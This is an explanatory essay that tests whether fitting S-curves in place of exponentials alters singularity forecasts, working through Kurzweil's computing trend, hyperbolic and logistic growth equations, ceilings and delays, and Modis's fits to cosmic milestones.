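# Does replacing exponential trend lines with S-curves change the conclusion of singularity arguments?

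## The argument from trend lines and the S-curve objection

A technological singularity is a hypothetical time when technology, above all machine intelligence, advances so far or so fast that it transforms human life beyond recognition. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress that kept speeding up and seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that outdoes people at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one of those tasks, such a machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, called this idea the "singularity" in the 1980s and 1990s. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) made it famous, and in it the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted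 a singularity in about 2045.

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion rests on a mechanism and needs no data about the past. Kurzweil instead measures something that has grown, fits a curve to the points, and extends it to predict a date. The common objection is that real growth follows S-curves, which flatten. A common reply is that an S-curve through the same points rests on the same assumptions as the line it replaces. This disagreement concerns only arguments from trends. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), Anders Sandberg judged that historical trend data probably can't be used to support or dispute an intelligence explosion, so Good's argument has to be assessed separately.

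### Growth curves in plain words

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time. The computer scientist Ed Felten gives examples in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP). A bank balance that earns 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and an economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23. Computing capacity doubles every 18 months, by the rule of thumb called Moore's law. All three grow exponentially and differ only in their growth rate, the percentage increase per unit of time. Growth rate is different from level, so a small bank balance can have a higher growth rate than a huge economy.

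An S-curve rises slowly, then fast, then levels off toward a ceiling that it never passes. The standard version, the logistic curve, is nearly exponential at first and climbs most steeply at its inflection point, where it reaches half its ceiling.

Kurzweil's own favourite illustration can serve for both curves. Lily pads on a lake double every few days. The owner sees that they cover less than 1% of the water and goes on holiday, and seven doublings later (a 128-fold increase) the pads have covered the lake and killed the fish. Kurzweil tells the story to show how suddenly exponential growth arrives. But the lake has a shore. Suppose that the pads start at 1% and that crowding slows them smoothly as the water fills:

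| Doubling periods elapsed | Exponential growth (% of lake) | Logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 |

For the first three periods, an observer with slightly noisy measurements could not tell the columns apart. By the tenth they differ elevenfold, and the exponential column has exceeded what a lake could hold well before then. The right-hand column keeps rising, but its growth rate falls from the start, from about 98% in the first period to 44% in the seventh and 9% in the tenth.

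### Kurzweil's trend argument

As a set of premises, an argument from a trend line runs like this:

1. Some measured quantity has grown along a regular curve until now.
2. The quantity will stay on that curve.
3. Once it reaches a certain level, or a certain speed, the change amounts to a singularity.
4. So the singularity arrives on the date when the extended curve gets there.

Kurzweil supports the first premise with two sets of data. The first is a milestone series, a list of major events in which shorter intervals indicate faster change. He plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, with both axes logarithmic. The result is a roughly straight line that falls from two billion years (origin of life to cells) to fourteen years (personal computer to World Wide Web). To answer the suspicion that he had chosen events to fit his conclusion, he pooled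 fifteen lists by different compilers and found the same slope. However, the physicist Theodore Modis had fitted an S-curve to milestones of this kind.

Kurzweil uses the milestones to argue that the pace of change is itself speeding up. He holds that the rate at which people replace one basic technical approach with another doubles every decade. By this estimate, the twentieth century achieved about twenty years of progress at the speed of the year 2000. The next twenty years' worth would take fourteen years, and the twenty after that only seven. The twenty-first century would achieve about 20,000 years of progress, about a thousand times as much as the twentieth, which is roughly the increase expected from ten doublings of the pace.

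His other body of data is the performance of information technology, chiefly how much computation a dollar buys. In 2005 he put the doubling time for price, speed and capacity at about a year and expected it to shorten, because cheaper technology attracts more money to improve it. *The Singularity is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel, extends the graph to cover 1939 to 2023 and reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did when the first book came out. That is about thirteen and a half doublings in some eighteen years, or one every sixteen months, which is also the figure the sequel gives. The trend remained exponential, but the predicted shortening of the doubling time does not appear in these numbers.

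The dates come next. By 2029, Kurzweil says, a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine converses by text so well that judges cannot tell it from a person. He first made this forecast in 1999 and has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules stricter than most. For 2045 the reasoning is less familiar. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), reconstructed it step by step:

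- In the early 2030s $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second, and the world will be spending a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new machines will therefore add at least 10²⁶ computations per second.
- That equals Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together. He does not count this as the singularity, because it does not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough.
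- By the mid-2040s $1,000 alone will buy 10²⁶ computations per second. A year's production will then exceed all human brainpower by a factor of a billion, and there he places the singularity.

So the date comes from the computing trend and a chosen level of computing power, while the milestone plot illustrates the claim and makes it more plausible. AI Impacts found the level hard to justify. If machines that match all human brains would not transform the world in the early 2030s, it is unclear why they would do so at a billion times that level. The figure makes more sense as an upper bound on when something disruptive should have happened. The reconstruction also showed that nothing in the calculation guarantees that the software will be ready when the hardware is. Kurzweil argues that understanding of the brain is growing exponentially, but he never compares the speed of that growth with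 that of hardware.

The same figures show how heavily the argument depends on the second premise. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes thirty doublings. For these to happen between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, the amount of computation per dollar must double about every five or six months. At the 2024 book's pace of one doubling every sixteen months, they would take forty years, and the threshold would not be reached until the 2070s. Kurzweil's date therefore requires the growth rate to rise well above anything in his own recent data, rather than just hold steady.

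### What a singularity would be

Whether an S-curve threatens this conclusion depends on what "singularity" means. Sandberg collected nine meanings from the literature, including accelerating change, the arrival of superintelligence, and a horizon beyond which nobody can predict, and complained that writers shift between them. Three meanings need to be distinguished when the dispute is about the shape of a growth curve.

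An infinite-growth singularity is a finite date at which the fitted formula gives an infinite value. Exponential growth never produces one, however fast it is, but hyperbolic growth does because its percentage rate rises with the level reached. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the one before, and the doubling times add up to a finite total. In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff built a model of this type, in which the doubling time of computing power shrinks as the community of human and machine researchers grows. Machines join that community once they come near human ability. For an initial doubling time of four years, Sandberg calculated that the formula reaches infinity 4.62 years after machines come near human level if spending on AI is high, and after 21.51 years if spending is a hundredth of that.

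Hardly anyone takes such an infinity literally. Sandberg writes that "Few, if any, hold this to be plausible", and his one possible exception is the physicist Frank Tipler, whose Omega Point theory has a collapsing universe reach an infinite state of information at its end. Felten, in the Princeton CITP post, knows of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity in machine intelligence, since the doubling time would have to shrink to zero. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI that improves AI, doubts that anyone in the field believes in the infinity and treats it as a sign of where a model must stop matching reality. One blog post, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, did try to date the infinity by fitting hyperbolas to several AI statistics. For most of them, the best-fitting date fell at the edge of whatever range the author searched.

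Felten went further and wrote that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed this in a comment on the post. He pointed out that world population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Christiano agreed that growth rates cannot keep rising forever, but thought the useful question was whether the world economy could still reach growth of 10% or 100% a year. He suggested that most people would call a large enough increase a singularity.

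In the growth-mode sense, a singularity is a lasting shift to a much faster growth rate, comparable to the farming or industrial revolution. The economist Robin Hanson is the best-known proponent of this view. According to Sandberg's summary, Hanson fitted two million years of estimated world output with three exponential modes, whose doubling times were 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. The growth rate stays roughly constant within each mode, then quickly rises by a factor of a hundred or more in the shift to the next. If each mode lasts for about the same number of doublings, another shift should come in the twenty-first century. Output never becomes infinite in this model, and the farming and industrial revolutions count as past singularities.

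Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean a threshold, the date at which a capability passes a level said to transform everything. His vocabulary obscures this, because he explains the word by the function 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero, and by the centre of a black hole. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) describes technology that will appear to expand at infinite speed, and popular accounts have followed. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), for example, derives the name from "the point where a mathematical function breaks down". Yet the 2005 book also states that growth rates will remain finite, and in the 2024 sequel Kurzweil calls the term a metaphor for people's present inability to comprehend such a large change. In an interview on WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, he said that by 2045 the intelligence of the combined human and machine civilisation will have grown a billionfold,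 and "that's such a profound transformation that we call it a singularity". The sequel has people extending their minds "many millions-fold" by the same year. These figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the threshold is loosely defined if it can be put in the millions or the billions without changing the date.

As Sandberg reports it, knowledge in Kurzweil's model grows at an ever-rising rate but stays finite at every date, because computing resources grow at a steady exponential rate that doesn't depend on knowledge. If growing knowledge also increased those resources, the model would reach infinity at a finite date. Sandberg saw no clear reason for leaving this feedback out.

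In one of the nine senses of "singularity", an S-curve produces the singularity instead of counting against it. Some writers, including Modis, define the singularity as the inflection point of a logistic curve, when change stops accelerating and starts to slow. Sandberg gives a rationale for this definition. If the universe holds a finite stock of useful facts, knowledge will first grow exponentially and then saturate as new facts become harder to find. The singularity would then be the historically brief transition from a world without technology to one with nearly all the technology there can be.

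### The objection and the reply

The objection is usually stated as the slogan "every exponential becomes an S-curve". Growth uses up something, such as raw materials or potential customers, and slows when that runs short. An epidemic, for example, spreads exponentially until few people remain to catch the disease. Expanding into space only delays the limit. Sandberg notes that a civilisation expanding at the speed of light in every direction gains volume only as the cube of time, which any exponential eventually exceeds. No physical quantity can therefore grow exponentially forever, and anyone who predicts a date by extending an exponential trend assumes, without argument, that growth will not slow before then. If it slows sooner, it may level off below the threshold for a singularity, which would then never happen. *Position*, a 2026 paper subtitled *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*,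 applies this reasoning to recent measurements of AI systems.

Defenders of the trend line can answer that the S-curve keeps the assumption it was meant to remove, that a smooth formula fitted to the past will hold in the future. It also measures the same quantity and uses the same data, and adds only a ceiling. While growth is far below that ceiling, the points look much the same wherever it lies, as the first rows of the lily-pad table show, so the person drawing the curve has to get the ceiling from elsewhere. If the ceiling is far above the threshold, the S-curve crosses the threshold at almost the same date as the exponential did, and if it is below the threshold, the singularity disappears. The conclusion therefore depends on the choice of ceiling, which switching to an S-curve does nothing to justify.

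Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, gives a narrower answer ("sigmoid" is another word for an S-curve). Alexander grants that the slogan is true but denies that it helps predict when growth will slow. He notes that forecasters expected solar installations to level off year after year, but growth continued. Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves and expects new ones to take over as old ones flatten. He describes a final limit, reached when intelligence is using nearly all the matter and energy in our part of the universe for computation. His critics also expect a limit, but their estimates differ from his by many orders of magnitude.

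## What each curve implies about whether and when

How much a limit to growth affects a predicted date depends on the curve, and each curve follows from an assumption about how fast a quantity grows at each level. Let x be the level, scaled to equal 1 at the start, and let x′ be its increase per year. The growth rate is then x′/x.

### Three equations and their solutions

Exponential growth has the same growth rate, r, at every level:

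x′ = rx, with the solution x = eʳᵗ

t is the time in years and e is about 2.718. Growth compounds continuously, so the doubling time is 0.69/r years (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). The curve reaches a level L after (ln L)/r years, so it eventually passes every finite level but never becomes infinite.

Hyperbolic growth raises x to a power above 1:

x′ = rx¹⁺ᵇ, with b greater than zero

The growth rate is now rxᵇ, which starts at r and climbs. Dividing both sides by x¹⁺ᵇ and integrating gives x⁻ᵇ = 1 − brt, or

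x = 1/(1 − brt)^(1/b)

The bracket shrinks to zero at t = 1/(br), when x becomes infinite. Each doubling takes 2⁻ᵇ times as long as the one before, so with b = 1 the doubling time halves at every step. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a simplified version of Solomonoff's model in which the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes half a year, and speed becomes infinite after four years.

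In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec reached the same equation from a different assumption, that each fixed addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially. If computers add it in proportion to their speed V, then V′ = V², which is hyperbolic growth with b = 1. Economists still use models of this type. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. It reached a singularity within six years when AI did all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors.

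Johansen and Sornette (2001) point out in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that any positive b, however small, produces an infinity. But the date depends heavily on b. At a starting growth rate of 3% a year, infinity is 33 years away if b is 1, 333 years away if b is 0.1, and more than 3,000 years away if b is 0.01.

The logistic curve multiplies exponential growth by the fraction of room still left below the ceiling K:

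x′ = rx(1 − x/K), with the solution x = K/(1 + (K − 1)e⁻ʳᵗ)

*Analysis of Logistic Growth Models* (Tsoularis, 2001) traces the logistic equation to Pierre-François Verhulst, who wanted a population model with a saturation level. The growth rate falls linearly as x rises, from about r when x is small to zero when x reaches the saturation level K.

Of the three curves, only the hyperbola reaches infinity in finite time, so replacing an exponential with a logistic does not remove an infinity.

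A rising growth rate does not guarantee a singularity either. Ord gives a general test for any growth law x′ = f(x). Climbing a small distance dx takes a time dx/f(x), so the time needed to climb to infinity is the integral of 1/f(x). If the integral is finite, there is a singularity. It is finite for x¹⁺ᵇ and infinite for x, but it is also infinite for x·log(x), whose growth rate rises without limit. That law produces double-exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil preferred it to hyperbolic growth. Sandberg reports his argument that a network's value to each of its n users rises only with log n, which makes its total value proportional to n·log(n). Ord's example of a rising growth rate without a singularity is a capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the capability would grow roughly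 as e raised to the power 0.05t², with t in months. It would increase more than a thousandfold in a year but remain finite at every date.

The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two types of growth explosion in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In Type I, growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date. They interpret Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity in 2045 as Type I and Vinge's singularity as Type II.

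### How long a ceiling delays a threshold

For a threshold singularity such as Kurzweil's, rearranging the logistic solution shows how much delay to expect:

x/(1 − x/K) = Aeʳᵗ

A is a constant, very close to 1 if growth starts far below the ceiling. The right-hand side is an ordinary exponential, the one that the logistic follows almost exactly in its early stages. At the moment when the logistic reaches L, this matching exponential has already reached L/(1 − L/K). It passed L itself some time before, and has since grown by a factor of 1/(1 − L/K). At a growth rate of r, this takes

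delay = −(1/r)·ln(1 − L/K)

As L approaches K, the delay grows without limit. If L equals or exceeds K, the logistic never reaches L. The next table gives the delay in doubling times of the early exponential, then in calendar time for doubling times of sixteen months (Kurzweil's recent figure for computing per dollar) and 23 years (an economy growing at 3%).

| Threshold as a share of the ceiling | Delay in doubling times | Delay if doubling takes 16 months | Delay if doubling takes 23 years |
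|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.014 | 1 week | 4 months |
| 10% | 0.15 | 2.4 months | 3.5 years |
| 50% | 1 | 16 months | 23 years |
| 90% | 3.3 | 4.4 years | 77 years |
| 99% | 6.6 | 8.9 years | 154 years |
| 100% or more | never reached | never reached | never reached |

The lily pads fit this pattern. Starting from 1% of the lake, they would cover half of it after 5.6 doubling periods without crowding and 6.6 with crowding.

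For most ceilings, the S-curve either hardly changes the date or prevents the event. Kurzweil's threshold was 10²⁶ computations per second for $1,000. If $1,000 could never buy more than 10²⁵, it would never reach the threshold. If the ceiling were 10²⁷ and the doubling time sixteen months, the threshold would come about two and a half months late. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil gives much higher ceilings. He puts the peak potential of a one-kilogram computer at 10⁴² calculations per second and the capacity of the whole universe at about 10⁹⁰. With the same doubling time, a ceiling of 10⁴² would delay the threshold by about six billionths of a second.

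A long but finite delay occurs only if the ceiling happens to lie slightly above the threshold. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the ceiling lies between a thousandth of the threshold and a thousand times the threshold, and spreads the probability evenly over those six factors of ten. There is then a 50% chance that the curve never reaches the threshold, a 45% chance that it does so less than one doubling time late, and a 5% chance of a longer delay.

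These figures assume a logistic curve, and other S-curves slow down differently. Stuart Armstrong's *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* describes any S-curve as a growth term held back by a dampening term. In an epidemic, the logistic's dampening term assumes that everyone has equally many contacts, chosen at random, so that when half the population is infected, half of each carrier's contacts are already infected. Real dampening can begin earlier or later, and some of it may not start until growth is well advanced. When the ceiling is known, Armstrong suggests drawing the pure exponential first and then estimating how far the real curve will lag behind it.

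The delay also depends on the shape of the S-curve. Tsoularis reviews a curve that F. J. Richards fitted to plant growth, which replaces x/K in the logistic equation with (x/K) raised to a power β. The delay then becomes −(1/βr)·ln(1 − (L/K)ᵝ). With β = ½, the growth rate starts to fall early, and growth reaches a threshold at 10% of the ceiling 1.1 doubling times late, compared with 0.15 for the logistic curve. With β = 2, the growth rate starts to fall late, and the delay is under a hundredth of a doubling time. At 90% of the ceiling, the delays are 8.6 doubling times for β = ½ and 1.2 for β = 2. So even when the ceiling is ten times the threshold, an exponential forecast of the date is less accurate if the growth rate starts to fall early. Whatever the shape, growth never reaches a threshold at or above the ceiling.

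Growth without a ceiling can also miss a predicted date by a wide margin, so showing that no ceiling exists isn't enough to defend the date. If b is negative in x′ = rx¹⁺ᵇ, the growth rate falls as x rises, but x keeps growing forever. Aghion and colleagues take this possibility seriously because new ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, for an AI as much as for people. With b = −½ and a starting growth rate of 3%, x takes about 1,900 years to reach 900 times its starting level. A plain exponential with the same starting rate takes 227 years. A logistic with its ceiling at 1,000 times the starting level takes 303, even though it has to reach 90% of that ceiling.

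### Hyperbolic growth with a ceiling

The same brake can act on hyperbolic growth:

x′ = rxᵇ·x(1 − x/K)

This is a special case of the "hyperlogistic" equation, which Tsoularis credits to a researcher named Blumberg. No solution can pass K, so the infinity disappears. But the growth rate is now rxᵇ(1 − x/K), in which one factor rises with x while the other falls. Setting its derivative to zero puts the peak at

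x = Kb/(1 + b)

Below this level, the percentage growth rate rises, which never happens in a logistic. The curve is steepest at a higher level, K(1 + b)/(2 + b). With b = 1, the percentage growth rate peaks at half the ceiling and the curve is steepest at two thirds of it.

The next table shows how many years four curves take to reach various levels. All start at level 1 with a growth rate of 3% a year. The ceilings are at 1,000, and the hyperbolas have b = 1.

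| Level reached | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbola | Hyperbola with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 76.8 | 77.1 | 30.0 | 30.1 |
| 100 | 153.5 | 157.0 | 33.0 | 33.2 |
| 900 | 226.7 | 303.5 | 33.3 | 33.6 |
| 2,000 | 253.4 | never | 33.3 | never |
| Infinity | never | never | 33.3 | never |

The ceiling delays the exponential's reaching 900 by 77 years and the hyperbola's by less than four months. For any threshold below the ceiling, whether growth is exponential or hyperbolic matters far more in this example than whether there is a ceiling. The capped hyperbola's growth rate peaks at 750% a year, enough to double the level in 34 days. The rate stays above ten times its starting value for only about three and a half years, but the level rises almost a hundredfold in that time. Ord similarly says of models of AI that improves AI that a hyperbola will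 probably stop fitting at an earlier date than an exponential would, but not necessarily at a lower level.

The size of the surge depends on b as well as on the ceiling. With the ceiling still at 1,000, the growth rate starts at 3% a year and peaks at 37% if b is ½, but at only 4.3% if b is 0.1. If x is already above Kb/(1 + b), the surge is over and the growth rate can only fall.

All of this assumes a fixed ceiling. In human history, tools, farming and fossil fuels have raised the number of people that the Earth can feed. Johansen and Sornette build this into a logistic equation, p′ = rp(K − p), where p is population and K is the ceiling. If K rises faster than in proportion to p, the −p term in the parentheses becomes negligible and growth turns hyperbolic, reaching infinity at a finite date, so an equation designed to produce an S-curve produces a singularity. This result depends on how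 the equation is written. In this version, raising K also raises the growth rate of a small population. In the usual version, p′ = rp(1 − p/K), raising K only reduces the slowdown near the ceiling, and growth returns to an exponential at rate r. So a ceiling that keeps rising is enough to sustain exponential growth, but hyperbolic growth also requires that progress raise the growth rate itself.

### An S-curve in the growth rate

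In all the S-curves so far, the level flattens and the growth rate ends at zero. A different claim, easily confused with this one, is that the growth rate itself follows an S-curve, starting low, rising quickly and settling at a higher value. The level then grows exponentially for good. If an economy's growth rate rose from 3% to 30% a year in this way, its doubling time would fall permanently from 23 years to 2.3 years. Hanson's sequence of economic growth modes has this form.

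On a graph with a logarithmic vertical scale, such a history is a gentle straight line that bends upward into a steep one. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* notes that growth during the bend is faster than exponential, although the growth modes before and after it are exponential. Someone who fitted a hyperbola to the bend alone would wrongly predict that growth reaches infinity. The essay adds that in financial markets faster-than-exponential growth is usually a bubble, with no new growth mode after it.

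There are several reasons to expect a cap on the growth rate. Ord stresses the time that one round of improvement takes, in which an AI system helps to build its successor. He calls this the generation time. A continuous equation such as x′ = rx¹⁺ᵇ treats improvements as taking effect instantly, but real rounds of chip design or model training take months or years. If no round can be shorter than some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fits before any date. If each round adds a finite amount, infinity is then out of reach, however large the gains. An infinity requires the rounds to shrink toward zero so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and Ord thinks this highly unlikely. Suppose instead that rounds shorten until they reach a minimum, and that each one multiplies capability by the same factor. The growth rate then climbs while the rounds are getting shorter and stays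 constant afterwards. (If each round adds a fixed amount instead, growth ends up as a straight line.)

Land and other natural resources can cap the growth rate too. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, consider an economy in which machines can do all the work. If nothing else were scarce, output would grow faster than exponentially. But if the supply of land is fixed, long-run growth in their model equals the rate of technical progress divided by one minus capital's share of income. Automation raises that share from 33% to 95% if land earns the remaining 5%. With technical progress of 1% a year, growth would rise from about 1.5% a year to 20% and stay there.

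Research may also be hard to divide among more and more workers. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that adding AI researchers doesn't always speed up progress, as it does in standard models. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and a million researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work. If the tools for dividing up research improve fast enough, growth still explodes. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell says how fast these tools improve is an important empirical question that researchers have barely studied.

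A limit on the growth rate does not stop an exponential from crossing a threshold. In the economy example, a lasting jump in annual growth from 3% to 30% would bring a 900-fold increase after 23 years instead of 227. Evidence that acceleration must end therefore doesn't show that growth will stop. Growth may also reach two limits in turn, first on its rate and then on its total size. Ord sketches an intelligence explosion that begins as an exponential at human speed, accelerates while generation times fall, continues as a faster exponential and finally levels off under a ceiling. Someone partway through that explosion could correctly predict an S-curve while most of the growth was still to come.

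The table sets out what each substitution does to each meaning of "singularity".

| Meaning | Logistic in place of an exponential | Ceiling added to a hyperbola | S-curve in the growth rate in place of a hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-growth singularity | No change, since neither curve has one | Removed | Removed |
| Threshold singularity at level L | Delayed by −(1/r)·ln(1 − L/K) if L is below K, otherwise cancelled | Delayed, often only slightly, if L is below K; otherwise cancelled | Still reached for any finite L, though the date may be later |
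| Growth-mode singularity | No change, since neither curve's growth rate ever rises | At most a temporary surge, whose size depends on b and K | Occurs if the new growth rate is much higher than the old one |

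## Cosmic milestones fitted with an exponential and an S-curve

Theodore Modis collected the dates behind one of Kurzweil's milestone plots. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he fitted an exponential and an S-curve to them, preferred the S-curve, and concluded, contrary to Kurzweil, that change had just passed its fastest point.

### From 302 events to 28 milestones

Modis began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. A logistic curve fitted them well, but critics suspected bias in the choice of events, so he chose twelve lists that other people had made. These included a "cosmic calendar" by the astronomer Carl Sagan, which compresses the history of the universe into a single year, a timeline from the American Museum of Natural History, and a list by the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. Modis added a list of his own, for a total of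 302 dates from the big bang to the present.

He plotted them on a time axis whose steps grow longer toward the past, and the dates fell into clusters. He merged each cluster into one "canonical" milestone, which left 28. The first is the big bang, and the nineteenth is the invention of agriculture. The last two are a cluster around 1950 (the structure of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy) and another around 1995 (the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome).

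To turn these dates into a quantity that could grow, Modis defined the importance of a milestone as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all 28 are equally important, since a list of only the very greatest events should contain little variation. It follows that

change at a milestone = constant ÷ years until the next milestone

A milestone followed by the next one after 50 years counts for twice as much change as one followed after 100 years. Each value is a growth-rate point. The latest milestone has no value until the next one occurs, so 28 milestones yield 27 points. Whether gaps between chosen events can measure the speed of change at all is open to dispute.

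The recent points have the weakest support. Of the twelve outside lists, only Sagan's dealt with the twentieth century, and its calendar format distorted the spacing of events. Modis included his own list partly to fill this gap. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) later listed further weaknesses: Boyer's list came without dates, so Modis supplied them; Modis's own list consisted of guesses heavily influenced by the other lists; and one source was a biology professor's class assignment.

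### The two fits

Modis fitted both curves against the milestone number (first, second, third and so on) instead of the calendar date. He argued that milestones crowd so densely into recent times that neither curve could follow them in ordinary time. With x as the milestone number, his exponential is

change = e^(0.7554x − 23.749)

The S-curve describes accumulated change, which levels off at a ceiling M. Change per milestone is the slope of that curve, which rises and falls in a bell shape:

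change = Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀)))(1 + e^(α(x − x₀)))]

The best fit had α = 0.7735, M = 0.1375 and an inflection point x₀ at milestone 27.89. Milestone 27 falls in 1950 and milestone 28 in 1995, so the inflection point corresponds to about 1990. The fit implies that half of all the change that will ever occur in the universe had occurred by then.

Modis gave the logistic a confidence level of 70% and the exponential one of 30%. Each figure is the chance of a misfit at least as large as the one he found, if the curve is correct and the error bars are accurate. Both curves are acceptable by that standard, but the figures are not the probabilities that each curve is right.

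A direct comparison seems to favor the S-curve. The exponential is the special case of a logistic curve whose inflection point lies infinitely far ahead. Allowing a nearer inflection point lowers chi-squared, the usual measure of misfit, from 28.3 to 20.2, a drop that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. However, this result also depends on the error bars. Modis writes that he "arbitrarily" assigned the average error to clusters with only one entry, such as those for milestones of the last hundred years.

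Converting the fitted values back into years shows where the S-curve gains its advantage:

| Milestone | Date | Actual years to the next | Exponential fit | S-curve fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24: printing press, scientific method | 1461 | 316 | 276 | 210 |
| 25: steam engine, French and American revolutions | 1777 | 123 | 130 | 108 |
| 26: electricity, cars, modern physics | 1900 | 50 | 61 | 62 |
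| 27: DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950 | 45 | 29 | 42 |
| 28: Internet, human genome | 1995 | still open in 2002 | 13 | 38 |
| 29 | | | 6.3 | 45 |
| 30 | | | 3.0 | 69 |

The exponential fits the intervals after 1461 and 1777 better, and the two curves fit the interval after 1900 equally well. The S-curve is clearly better only for the interval after 1950. Modis also observed in 2022 that the two fits are comparable except at the most recent point. The statistical case for a slowdown therefore depended on one interval, in the century that the outside lists had mostly left out.

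By 2012 he called the better fit and the position of the last point "weak arguments" and put more weight on what the exponential implies. If the exponential held, all possible change would occur within about 26 years, which he thought contrary to common sense. That is a good reason to reject the infinity, but it doesn't justify putting the peak in 1990, because an S-curve with a much higher ceiling would also avoid the infinity.

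Modis also looked for support in Richard Coren's list of 13 events. A logistic curve fitted the list very well, with a midpoint around 1860. Modis called the agreement with 1990 exceptionally good for such a coarse list, but said it must be partly luck. However, a peak in 1860 would mean that milestones became rarer during the twentieth century, whereas the intervals in Modis's own series kept shrinking, from 123 years to 50 and then 45.

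Modis also thought the pace of change seemed to have climbed in seven steps, each a small S-curve that rose and then levelled off. The last, which he called "scientific", began with the Renaissance and was nearly complete by 1900. He drew these curves by eye because each step had too few points for a proper fit. Since they describe the pace of change, each plateau is a period of steady change that is faster than the one before, somewhat like Hanson's growth modes. He expected the eighth step to lead down, but based this entirely on the large S-curve, since all seven earlier steps had led up.

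### The same curves in calendar time

An exponential in milestone number is not an exponential in time. In Modis's fit, the change per milestone grows by a factor of e^0.7554, or 2.13, at each step. Since change is inversely proportional to the interval, each interval is about 0.47 times as long as the one before. If the current interval lasts T years, then it and all later intervals together last

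T + 0.47T + 0.47²T + … = T/(1 − 0.47) ≈ 1.89T

Infinitely many milestones fit into this finite time. The time left is always 1.89 times T, the interval just beginning, so the number of milestones per year, 1/T, equals 1.89 divided by the time left. This rate follows a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a definite date.

Accumulated change also grows hyperbolically. Each milestone adds an amount 1/T over a period of T years, or 1/T² per year. Going back in time, these contributions shrink by a constant factor from one milestone to the next, so their total is proportional to 1/T. The yearly increase is therefore proportional to the square of the total, which is hyperbolic growth with b = 1, the same law as in Moravec's model of computer speed.

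The date at which the exponential fit reaches infinite change depends on where the count starts. The fit gives 13.4 years for the interval after milestone 28, and that interval and all later ones add up to about 25 years. Milestone 28 is dated 1995, so the consistent starting point is 1995, which puts infinite change in 2020. The 2002 paper counts from 2000, which puts it in 2025. In 2012 Modis gave the exponential's next milestones as 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, in line with a start in 1995. He then described a new milestone every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later, slightly later than 2020. He warned that the error could easily exceed 20 years.

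The same shift affects the S-curve's forecasts. In 2002, Modis published them as 2038, 2083 and 2152, and in 2012 as 2033, 2078 and 2146. The later dates are the ones that follow from 1995.

After the inflection point, the S-curve's intervals between milestones lengthen from 38 years to 45, 69, 124 and 245. The ratio of each interval to the one before rises toward e^0.7735, or about 2.2. The ten milestones after 1995 would take about 20,000 years to arrive.

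A short derivation connects this curve with the equations for growth in time. Write C for accumulated change. In a logistic, the change per milestone is proportional to C(1 − C/M). The interval is proportional to one divided by that amount. Dividing the change by the interval gives, approximately,

C′ = r[C(1 − C/M)]²

Well below the ceiling, this curve is the same hyperbola. Near the ceiling, the squared term makes the approach very slow. The remaining gap halves each time the period since the peak doubles, whereas in an ordinary logistic it halves in a fixed number of years. So in calendar time, what Modis calls an exponential is a hyperbola, and what he calls a logistic is a hyperbola with a ceiling. Replacing the first with the second removes an infinity only because the original hyperbola had one.

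The S-curve still allows a great deal of change. In Modis's units, the Internet milestone and all later ones add up to 0.079, compared with 0.058 for all earlier ones, back to the big bang. The milestones of 1995, 2033 and 2078 account for four fifths of that 0.079. These units do not define how much change would amount to a threshold singularity, so the fit cannot show whether one lies above or below the curve's ceiling.

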